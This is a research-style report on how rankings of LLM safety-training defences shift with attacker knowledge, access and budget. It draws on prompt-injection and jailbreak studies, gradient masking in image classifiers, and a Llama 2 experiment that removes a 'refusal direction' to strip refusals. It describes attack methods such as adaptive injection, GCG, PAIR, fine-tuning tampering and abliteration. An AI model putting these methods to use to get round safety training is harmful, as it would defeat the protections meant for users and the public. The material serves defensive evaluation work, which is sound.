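# How rankings of safety training methods change with assumed attacker knowledge

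## Safety training methods and levels of attacker knowledge

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. There are several methods for this training, and researchers compare them by attacking the trained models and counting how often the attacks succeed. Which method works best can depend on what the attacker knows.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Against five kinds of pre-existing attack text, PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, did best on average, with 3.3% of attacks succeeding. MetaSecAlign, which retrains the model itself, came second at 3.5%. Against attackers who watched the defended system and revised their texts, MetaSecAlign came first at 12.5% and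 PIGuard came last at 33.8%, slightly worse than no defence.

PIGuard's lead under the old texts was only four successful attacks in 2,100 runs. The researchers tested the revising attackers on only 40 cases, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable on them, so the jump from 3.3% to 33.8% reflects both a stronger attacker and harder cases. Still, they tested all seven defences on the same cases in each round. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, PIGuard again did worst against the revising attackers and MetaSecAlign did best.

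### What each method changes in the model

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text in fragments called tokens, turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is much of what they mean by a model's internal activity.

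A safety training method is any change to a model's weights meant to make it refuse harmful requests or resist manipulation. Filters like PIGuard and protective instructions in the prompt don't count, because they leave the weights unchanged. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts defences into five types by the stage at which they act. It describes only one type, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), as updating the weights.

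**Supervised safety fine-tuning** trains a model to imitate example answers. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a model usually first learns to predict huge amounts of internet text, and its developers then train it on a much smaller set of exemplary answers. In safety training, many of these answers are refusals. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers collect adversarial prompts for the training set and add harmless requests that look dangerous, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Meta's Llama 2 chat models went through this kind of training. The training changes whichever weights make the desired answers more probable, and developers do not choose which ones. Researchers disagree about how deep the changes go.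 Some see a thin wrapper around intact capabilities, while others find real changes in the model's internal representations.

**Preference optimisation** trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of a single right answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The SecAlign defences, of which MetaSecAlign is the latest, use this kind of preference training. Their preferred answer ignores an instruction planted in a document,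 and their rejected answer obeys it. As with imitation, training can change any of the weights, but the model also gets examples of what to avoid.

In **adversarial training on inputs**, an algorithm searches for prompts that get past the model, and the developer trains the model to respond properly to them. According to NIST, stronger attacks in training produce a more resilient model, but this takes considerable computing. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding a single attack prompt can take thousands of model evaluations. In RETA, a recent example from He and colleagues, one model writes attack texts, the researchers keep those that work, and a second model trains on the collection. The attacker searches against a frozen, undefended copy of the second model, so the second model never trains on attacks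 aimed at its own later state. This may matter because, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), only training with the search inside the loop has given meaningful robustness in image recognition, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

**Latent adversarial training** disturbs the activity of a model's hidden layers instead of altering its prompts. Words are discrete, so nobody can change a prompt by a tiny amount in the way one can brighten a pixel. Some researchers disturb the embeddings for the same reason, but latent adversarial training acts on later layers. The developer searches for a disturbance of limited size that would bring out the bad behaviour, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. Abbas and colleagues applied such disturbances at the fourth of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. The method is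 attractive because the developer doesn't need examples of the prompts that a future attacker will write. Yu and colleagues avoid the search by erasing the "refusal feature", which is the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests, and training the model to refuse harmful requests without it.

Zou and colleagues introduced **circuit breakers**, also called representation rerouting, in 2024. The method targets the harmful answer more than the request. One part of the training changes the model's internal activity during harmful output, while another keeps its activity on ordinary text the same. Yu and colleagues describe this as short-circuiting the process by which the model gathers information about an unsafe request. A model with circuit breakers might start to comply with a request for malware and then trail off into useless text.

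### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

These methods defend against different kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and tries to get an answer that the developer wants the model to withhold. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, but a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing the user's work. NIST also describes direct prompt injection, where the user tries to override the instructions of whoever built the application. Injections exploit the design of language models, which take in instructions and data through the same channel.

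Refusing is enough to stop a jailbreak, but a model facing an injection must still complete the user's task. He et al. therefore measure how often the planted task succeeds, how often the user's task gets done under attack, and how often it gets done without an attack. A defense can improve the first measure while worsening the second. PromptGuard, another filter in their test, cut the average success rate of fixed injections on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 10.3%, but the share of attacked runs that completed the user's task fell from 44.5% to 25.5%.

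So care is needed when ranking defences against jailbreaks, such as circuit breakers, alongside defences against prompt injections, such as MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues attacked both circuit breakers and MetaSecAlign, mostly on the benchmarks from each defence's original evaluation, and they warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

For jailbreaks, Xu and colleagues define an attack as a transformation *T* that turns a harmful request *P*, which the model would normally refuse, into a new prompt *T(P)*. A judge, which may be a person or another model, reads the response alongside the original *P* and decides whether it fulfils the harmful purpose. The judge does not see *T(P)*, because the transformation may hide what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the attack obtains the harmful result, so a lower rate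 is better for the defender. For injections, a program can often judge success by checking whether the model carried out the planted task.

Other studies report the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model still refuses under attack (higher is better). The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a model can also produce nonsense that neither refuses the request nor helps the attacker.

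### What the attacker knows, can reach and can spend

Researchers often sum up an attacker in one word, "black-box" or "white-box". The word runs together knowledge, access and budget, which can vary separately.

Knowledge means what the attacker knows about the target's defence, training and architecture. Access means what the attacker can use or change. For generative models, NIST lists several kinds of access, including sending queries, planting material in documents that the model will read, controlling part of the training data, and changing the model itself. Budget covers queries, computing, time and human effort.

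MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, shows how attacker knowledge can affect success even when access stays the same. It runs an agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. A search attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about this mechanism, and in 95% when the attacker had a full description of MELON.

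Query budgets vary even more. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known automated attack, needs about 256,000 queries in its standard form to generate one 20-token string. Four of the six adaptive attacks that He and colleagues ran had budgets of 80 to 260 queries per case.

Testers can also use greater knowledge to make up for less effort. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain Google DeepMind's reasoning that a real criminal might put in far more effort than a company's own testers, so the company may compensate by giving its testers full knowledge of the defences. A test with an unrealistically well-informed attacker may then reasonably approximate an attack by someone who knows little but puts in more effort. Nobody has worked out how much knowledge makes up for a given amount of effort.

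Experts disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, because they need only the interface that every user has, and treats white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. Nasr and colleagues follow a computer security rule from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows its design. The rule seems right to me for safety training, since developers publish many of their methods and attackers can read them.

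The rule suits safety training because developers publish many of their methods. Secrecy about the model itself can also fail. NIST describes attackers who extract details of a model by querying it and then use those details to mount stronger attacks.

### From a direct request to tampering

Attackers differ in how far their choice of *T* can depend on the model under test. Some reuse old prompts, so their *T* was fixed before the model existed. Others transfer an attack, having chosen *T* by studying a different model. Others tamper with the model itself, with or without also changing the prompt.

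| Attack | What the attacker knows of the target | What the attacker can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing | The ordinary interface | Almost none |
| Fixed attack set | Nothing; the prompts are older than the target | The ordinary interface | Copying |
| Transferred attack | Perhaps which models resemble it | Another model in full, the target through its interface | Computing on the other model |
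| Search by queries | What its answers reveal, sometimes its defence | The ordinary interface, many times over | Queries |
| Gray-box attack | A part, such as output probabilities, the training method or a related model | Depends on the part | Queries and computing |
| White-box attack | Weights and internal activity | Everything, but changes only the input | Computing |
| Tampering attack | From very little to everything | The weights or the internal activity, to change them | Training data and computing |

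Yu and colleagues used attacks from several of these rows. One was a fixed set of handwritten jailbreak templates already in circulation. Another, PAIR, uses a second language model to prompt the target and revise the prompt after each refusal. GCG uses the target's weights, but the attacks it finds can transfer from small open models to large commercial ones. This is why NIST regards open models as a route to attacks on closed ones.

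Tampering does not take great skill. *TamperBench* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress refusals, and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. Anyone who downloads a model can change it freely, and customers of a closed model may be able to change it through a fine-tuning service without seeing its weights. These customers know less than a white-box attacker but can change the model, which a white-box attacker, as defined here, cannot. The rows of the table therefore do not run strictly from the weakest attacker to the strongest.

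### No agreed meaning for "gray-box"

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of attacker access, none of which is gray-box. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which show which small change would push the output in a desired direction. With "blackbox (with logits)" access, the attacker sends inputs and receives the model's scores for every possible next token. With "blackbox (generation only)" access, the attacker sees only the finished text.

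Other researchers use a gray-box category but disagree about what belongs in it. Nasr and colleagues apply the term "black-box" to an attacker who sees next-token probabilities but not the weights, and NIST likewise classifies attacks that use a model's confidence scores as black-box. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) call the same attacker gray-box, and the 2024 paper also includes access to embeddings and the activity of inner neurons in that category. *SelfGrader* (2026) classifies access to such confidence scores as white-box.

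NIST defines a gray-box attacker differently, as one who might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Read literally, this includes someone who downloads an open model without its training data, whom Nasr and colleagues would call a white-box attacker. NIST is inconsistent here, because it says elsewhere that open models offer ready white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigators after an incident, uses grey-box access to mean access to a deployed system's logs and prompts but not the model's internals.

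Two "gray-box" results may assume attackers with entirely different knowledge. The label is informative only when the researcher specifies what the attacker knew.

### Adaptive attacks and white-box attacks

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test, and it does not require access to the model's weights. In the threat model of He and colleagues, attackers know every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, but they can observe only the agent's behaviour, so they plant a text, watch how the agent responds and revise the text. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers two commercial models whose weights are secret, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It reports that attacks that adapted to the model's answers did far better than fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it up.

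NIST's taxonomy is inconsistent about whether adaptive attacks require knowledge of the system. Its definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive ones because both involve such knowledge, but it later describes Crescendo as adaptive, although that attack needs only a conversation with the model.

An attacker can also have full access to a model without adapting the attack to its defence. The classic case comes from image recognition, where some defences masked the gradients that standard attacks follow. These defences looked strong because standard attacks failed even when the attacker had all the weights. Researchers then broke several of them, without any additional access, by writing an attack that replaced the masked step with an approximation. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers repeat the mistake with language models when they run a generic algorithm such as GCG without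 adjusting it to the defence.

The line between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks is not sharp. GCG fits its prompt to the target's weights, so in one sense it always adapts. He et al. count an attacker as adaptive if they observe the system and revise the attack. Nasr et al. count only an attacker who changes strategy to counter the design of the defence and spends considerable resources doing so. A report that a method withstood "adaptive attacks" can therefore mean that it withstood eighty automatic queries or a determined effort by people who had studied the defence.

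## Why a ranking can reverse when the attacker knows more

An attacker who learns more about a model keeps every attack they already had. Someone who holds the weights can still paste in an old jailbreak prompt or transfer an attack from another model. The sets of attacks available at each level of knowledge are therefore nested. Let *A*₁ be a fixed attack set, let *A*₂ add transferred attacks to *A*₁, and let *A*₃ add white-box attacks to *A*₂.

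Write *s*(*a*, *m*) for the success rate of attack *a* against safety training method *m*, and score the method by the most successful attack in the set:

*S*ₖ(*m*) = the maximum of *s*(*a*, *m*) over all attacks *a* in *A*ₖ

Adding attacks to a set cannot lower its maximum, so *S*₁(*m*) ≤ *S*₂(*m*) ≤ *S*₃(*m*) for every method. This assumes that the test requests, the judge and the attack budget stay the same (extra attempts can reverse a ranking on their own). But the inequality puts no limit on how far each score rises, and two methods can rise at very different rates. Here is an invented example:

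| Attacks available | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | 2% | 8% | A |
| Plus transferred attacks | 10% | 20% | A |
| Plus white-box attacks | 90% | 45% | B |

The ranking reverses when the leader's score rises more than the rival's and the difference exceeds the original gap. From the first row to the last, A's score rises by 88 points and B's by 37, a difference of 51, while A's original lead was 6. A tester who stopped at transferred attacks would have seen A's lead grow from 6 points to 10, and might have concluded that A's advantage increases with attacker knowledge.

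Tampering attacks don't fit this nesting. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model and a white-box attacker can each use attacks that the other can't, so the inequality does not apply between them.

Nobody can try every attack in a set, so a measured success rate is only a lower bound on the true score. If A's score is at least 2% and B's is at least 8%, either could be higher.

### What image classifiers add to the formal picture

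Most of the early evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel value by only a small amount, often up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

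For image classifiers, a mathematical proof can sometimes set a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked nine classifiers of handwritten digits. One came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and their attacks brought it down to 93.96%. The same attacks brought the runner-up down to 92.83%, which is below the leader's proven minimum, so no future attack under the same rules can reverse the order of those two.

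Results from image models also show why the score should be a maximum over attacks and not an average. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition that year that ranked defences by their average accuracy across all submitted attacks. The winner averaged 95.3%, but some attacks cut its accuracy to 11.8%. Another entry had the best worst-case accuracy, at least 53.6% against every attack.

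*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) suggests a stricter score, which uses the best attack for each image. If one attack works on half the test images and another works on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all of them. Adding attacks to the set can never lower this score.

### The consistency check

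Testers can use the inequality to catch their own mistakes. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on 20% of requests and a transferred attack succeeds on 35%. The white-box attacker could have used the transferred attack, so the true white-box score is at least 35%. The 20% result shows that the white-box search was weak and is not evidence that the model is robust.

Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among several signs of a faulty evaluation. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a guided search finds none. A third is that an attack with no limit on its changes succeeds less than 100% of the time, even though an attacker who may replace the whole picture should always succeed.

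*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) automated the check for a public leaderboard of image defences. The software raises a warning when an attack that only queries the model brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the white-box result. At the time of publication, one model had triggered the warning. The model's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but the standard tests found 18.5%. The researchers then reran the query attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%.

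Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because the white-box attack and the transferred attack may both be weak.

### Training fitted to known attacks

Scores rise at different rates partly because a model can learn to resist the attack used in its training without becoming robust in general. Tramèr and colleagues studied classifiers trained on an attack that computes the gradient once and takes a single step. They found that the training changed the models so that a single step no longer produced an effective attack, rather than making them robust. The images the attack produced on a trained model were easy to classify even for undefended models.

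Their remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which also trains the model on attacks computed on other, frozen models. The model cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients. The researchers compared the two methods on the same network design, Inception v3, using attacks on 10,000 images. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | Ensemble adversarial training |
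|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 24.2% |
| Single-step white-box attack | 26.6% | 43.3% |
| Most successful transferred attack | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Single-step white-box attack after a small random step | 64.8% | Similar |

Standard training does much better in the second row and worse in the third. Its 26.6% error rate also fails the consistency check, since a transferred attack caused more errors. The last row shows why. A small random step was enough to leave the region where the gradient is misleading, and the error rate more than doubled. Neither method has a clear advantage against that attack.

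The attack with full access gave the less trustworthy ranking because it made poor use of that access, so the reversal here is not from a naive attacker to an informed one. Ensemble training really was better against transferred attacks, but a developer who expected attackers to have the weights would have had little reason to prefer it.

### Gradient masking

The single-step result is a case of gradient masking: the gradients became uninformative, but the adversarial examples were still there.

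Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose developers claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking the gradient. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers wrote attacks for each problem, such as averaging the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defence's developers had set for attackers.

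Thermometer encoding is an example of such a reversal. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like mercury passing the marks on a thermometer. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against their own white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the stepped encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had seemed to add a lot of protection but made the model less robust, probably because the model had trained against a weak attack.

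The evidence was in the inventors' own results, where attacks transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

Masking can also happen by accident. Croce and Hein point out that when a classifier is extremely confident, the computer may round its gradients to zero. Dividing all the classifier's output scores by a constant can restore the gradients without changing any of its decisions. In their tests, two gradient attacks had full access to the same classifier's weights, but the classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under one and 0% under the other, which used a different formula to measure progress.

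### Internal representations shared between models

A transferred attack works when the target processes its input much like the model the attacker developed it on. A defence can therefore do well against transferred attacks by making the model unusual. That protection disappears once the attacker can develop attacks on the model itself.

SHIELD, an image defence from 2018, compresses each picture by randomly varying amounts and takes a majority vote among four classifiers. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 1,000 pictures against attackers with different levels of knowledge. The attackers tried to force a specific wrong label, the one to which the model gave the lowest probability.

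| What the attacker knows | Forced the chosen label | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Network design only | 0% | 38.1% |
| Design, defence and its settings, but no weights | 0% | 21.4% |
| Everything | 64.3% | 1.7% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 63.3%, so the attackers without access to the weights lowered accuracy substantially, but they could not force the labels they wanted. Counting only forced labels would have made the defence look perfect in the first two rows.

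SHIELD's four classifiers all started from the same trained network. Cornelius and colleagues built a second version with classifiers trained separately from scratch. The average similarity between the classifiers' weights fell from 0.64 to 0.42, where 1 means the weights are proportional, and the fully informed attacker's success rate fell from 64.3% to 48.9%. The researchers attribute the drop in the attacker's success to the lower similarity, since an attack that fools one classifier then carries over less well to the others. The new version was also more accurate before any attack, at 77%, so similarity may not be the whole explanation. Against an attacker who knew only the network design, the rate of forced labels was 0% for both versions, so it could not be used to rank them.

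*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), a much larger study, shows how the attacker's choice of practice model affects the ranking. It tested nine transferred attacks across 181 image classifiers. Attackers generally did better when the practice model and the target both had defensive training or both lacked it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, attacks from undefended practice models gave undefended targets an average error rate of 57.4% and defended targets 30.0%. Attacks from the most robust defended practice model gave undefended targets 32.0% and defended targets 32.7%.

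The flip in order is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the defended classifiers made more errors before any attack, 28.3% against 24.2%. The attacks added less error to the defended classifiers, and the order did not flip on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

More importantly, earlier tests had badly underrated transferred attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended practice model added 4.6 points of error to defended targets, while the best attack from a defended one added 17.2 points, 3.73 times as much. Learning only whether the target had defensive training helped the attacker much less. In a game-theoretic calculation, it added at most 1.04 points over the best strategy without that information, because a sensible attacker would usually guess that the target was defended anyway.

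### Saturation

Attack success rates cannot exceed 100%, so methods that differ a lot against a moderate attacker may all have rates close to 100% against a strong one. If attacks succeed 99% of the time against method A and 98% against method B, the order is mostly due to chance. Whether the ranking reverses or stays the same at that level is weak evidence of how the methods compare.

Changing the measure can sometimes reveal a difference between defences that accuracy no longer shows. Under the fully informed attack, the original SHIELD labelled 17 of 1,000 pictures correctly and the version trained from scratch got 22 right, a gap that chance could easily produce. However, the attacker forced the chosen label on 643 pictures with the original and 489 with the version trained from scratch. Neither version protected accuracy, but the one trained from scratch made the attacker's more ambitious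 goal of forcing a particular label considerably harder.

### How much of a ranking survives

Looking at one pair of methods is enough to find a reversal. For a longer list, Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two orders agree. Rank the *n* methods under each attacker, and let *d* be the difference between a method's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones.

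If a stronger attacker moves the top-ranked of five methods to last place and the other four each move up one, the rank differences are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 20, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 120/120 = 0, even though the other four methods keep their order among themselves. The coefficient is useful for comparing whole rankings but can be misleading about the top. If only the top two methods swap places, ρ is 0.9, although a developer who wants the best method would now pick a different one.

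Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines three white-box attacks with one that only queries the model. It needs no tuning for each defence, and it counts an image as a failure for the model if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published classifiers without random components. In all but one case, it found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8.

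For the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers retested with pixel changes limited to 8 on a scale of 255, the Spearman correlation between the reported and retested rankings is 0.38. The highest reported accuracy under attack, 68.7%, fell to 36.45% in the retest. That classifier then ranked below an early version of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, whose accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Five defences account for most of the change in the ranking. Their claimed scores were between 57% and 69%, but fell to between 27% and 37%. Without them, the coefficient for the remaining twenty is 0.94. Excluding them means picking out the worst cases after the fact, but the result suggests that most of the developers had tested well enough to get the order roughly right. However, the badly tested defences were concentrated near the top, where anyone choosing a method would look.

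These reversals also came with little or no change in what the attacker could see, since white-box testing was already standard for such defences. They happened because the attacks in AutoAttack were better at finding inputs that fooled the models. Croce and Hein did not adapt these attacks to each defence, so an attacker who did might have lowered some of the scores further.

Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard and restricted entry to keep the ranking meaningful. They excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack tests these reliably. They also accept results from adaptive attacks and list the lowest accuracy found for each classifier. *RobustBench* reports that the best entries were still variants of adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes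 the leaderboard as the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind.

### From pictures to text

The inequality and the consistency check also apply to language models, since neither depends on the type of input. A language model can also learn to resist the attacks in its training and little else. Image researchers eventually gained confidence in their strongest tests, but that confidence carries over less well to tests of language models.

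Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers agreed on how far an attacker could change a picture, so they all searched the same set of possible attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models rarely sets any such limit. Attackers may use almost any text, and often they may change the model too. Fine-tuning would be a pointless attack on an image classifier, because anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it, but a language model retrained to give harmful help is a real danger. Two studies described as testing the strongest attacker may therefore use quite different attacks.

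Gradients are also much less useful for text, because words are discrete. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text. They observe that simple algorithms broke the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than any person could, but skilled people routinely beat the algorithms at attacking language models.

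This makes the consistency check especially important for language models. If a white-box gradient attack does worse than a person typing into a chat window, its success rate understates what an attacker with the weights could achieve. A white-box score has to include the best attacks that need no weights, and even then it may be far below the true maximum. No automated attack yet tests language models as reliably as AutoAttack tests image classifiers.

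Success is also harder to measure for jailbreaks, because a judge has to decide whether an attack worked. Rando and colleagues point out that an attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that the judge counts a successful attack as a failure.

A more hopeful view is that resisting jailbreaks may be easier than defending an image classifier. A classifier must label every picture correctly, while a model resisting jailbreaks only has to avoid one kind of output, whatever the context. If it is easier, the poor record of image defences understates what safety training can achieve. Rankings would still be no more reliable, because a developer can overestimate even a good defence by testing it with a weak attack.

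## An experiment on one model: latent adversarial training and refusal

In April 2025, Abbas and colleagues reported a rank reversal among three versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. Their attacker stopped the model from refusing by removing a pattern from its internal activity. The version trained with latent adversarial training ranked first when the attacker took the pattern from Meta's original chat model, and last when the attacker took it from the model under attack. The published figures are detailed enough to check this result, and they support only part of it.

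The first version (the supervised model) was the chat model as Meta released it. Abbas and colleagues treat it as the product of supervised safety fine-tuning, but its training also used a reward model for safety and context distillation, in which the model writes answers with a safety instruction in front of the prompt and then learns to give the same answers without it (Touvron and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Abbas and colleagues made the other two versions by training the chat model further, one with disturbances to its embeddings (the embedding model) and one with disturbances to a hidden layer (the latent model). They had no version with further training but no disturbances, so it is unclear how much of any change came from the disturbances and how much from the extra training.

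### The two training objectives

The training code came from Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), who set out both objectives in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. Split the network in two, with *f* for the layers up to some point and *g* for the rest, and let θ stand for the weights. For training example *i*, let *x*ᵢ be the embedded input and *y*ᵢ the desired answer. The loss *L* is a number that rises as the model makes the desired answer less probable. Embedding-space adversarial training solves

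min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ)), *y*ᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

and latent adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here δᵢ is the disturbance, ‖δᵢ‖ is its length and ε is the maximum length allowed. The inner maximization uses gradients to search for the most damaging disturbance, and the outer minimization uses them to adjust the weights against it.

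The objectives differ only in where δᵢ enters. In the first, the early layers process the disturbance along with the input, so the later layers only receive states that a slightly altered embedding would produce. In the second, the disturbance can push the model into states that no input produces. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because deeper layers represent text in a more compressed and abstract form, where a rare failure may be easier to find.

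The drawback is that ε has no natural scale. A disturbance of a given length has a different effect in the embeddings than at the fourth layer, and Casper and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose the size in a principled way. Any comparison of the two methods therefore depends partly on the ε chosen for each.

In both objectives, the search covers only disturbances that make the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues later developed a targeted version of latent training, in which the disturbance is meant to produce a particular harmful behaviour. The tests on newer models used this targeted version.

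### Refusal directions

The attack comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It removes the refusal direction, which is the same difference in average activity that Yu and colleagues call the refusal feature:

*r* = (mean activity on harmful instructions) − (mean activity on harmless instructions)

This is a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Dividing *r* by its length gives *r̂*, an arrow of length 1. For any state *x* of the residual stream, the product *r̂*ᵀ*x* measures how far *x* points along that arrow. The attack subtracts that part and leaves everything else:

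*x*′ = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂*ᵀ*x*)

Arditi and colleagues did this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, and the models then refused much less often. Adding the vector made them refuse more. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers call the vector a "refusal direction" because of its effect, but acknowledge that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

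The paper calls the attack a white-box jailbreak, but in this report's terms it is a tampering attack. An attacker can also build the subtraction permanently into the weights, with the same effect.

Abbas and colleagues computed a vector for each version of Llama 2 from 100 pairs of instructions. They then tested 520 harmful requests, 420 from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 100 written by GPT-4. Each attack removed either the model's own vector or one taken from another version. The table gives refusal rates under attack, with standard errors in brackets. Higher rates are better for the defender.

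| Model | Own vector | Supervised model's vector | Latent model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 20.38% (1.77) | Same as own | 10.77% (1.36) |
| Embedding | 38.08% (2.13) | 24.04% (1.87) | 13.65% (1.50) |
| Latent | 16.92% (1.64) | 25.77% (1.91) | Same as own |

When each model is attacked with its own refusal vector, the embedding-trained model is the most robust, followed by the supervised model and then the latent-trained one. When all three are attacked with the supervised model's vector, the latent-trained model is the most robust, followed by the embedding-trained model and then the supervised one. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training may protect better against known attacks but leave a model more exposed to an attack tailored to it.

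All of these rates are low. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, ran a similar attack on the same chat model with 550 other harmful questions. The model refused all of them before the attack and 20.7% afterwards, close to Abbas and colleagues' 20.38%. The embedding and latent models have no pre-attack refusal rate for comparison, so how much the attack reduced their refusals is unknown.

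### Does latent training concentrate refusal?

Abbas and colleagues had expected latent training to spread refusal over many directions, which would make it harder to remove. To test this, they subtracted the model's activity on each harmless instruction from its activity on the paired harmful one, then applied singular value decomposition to the differences. This method finds the direction that accounts for the most variance in the data, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on.

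| Model | First component | Second component | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 49.43% | 4.76% | 54.19% |
| Embedding | 43.76% | 4.79% | 48.55% |
| Latent | About 54% | About 20% | About 74% |

Latent training had concentrated the differences. The researchers propose that a concentrated pattern is easier to capture in one vector, so the latent model's vector works better for attacking both that model and the others. The results across models fit this explanation, since the larger a model's first component, the fewer requests it refused after its own vector was removed.

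However, this comparison covers only three models, and most of the extra concentration is in the second component. The first component is only about five points larger than in the supervised model. If the refusal vector lies mostly along the first component, removing that vector would leave most of the second in place, so a model that relied on both components should be harder to attack with one vector.

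It is also uncertain how much of this variance is related to refusal, because harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic and wording. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions in Llama-3.2-1B, a small undefended model. The first separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, and the second, the ordinary refusal direction, did so almost perfectly. Removing the first raised a harm score (from 0 to 1) to 0.40, while removing the refusal direction raised it to 0.54. A direction can therefore separate the two kinds of prompt very well without being the one the model relies on most to refuse.

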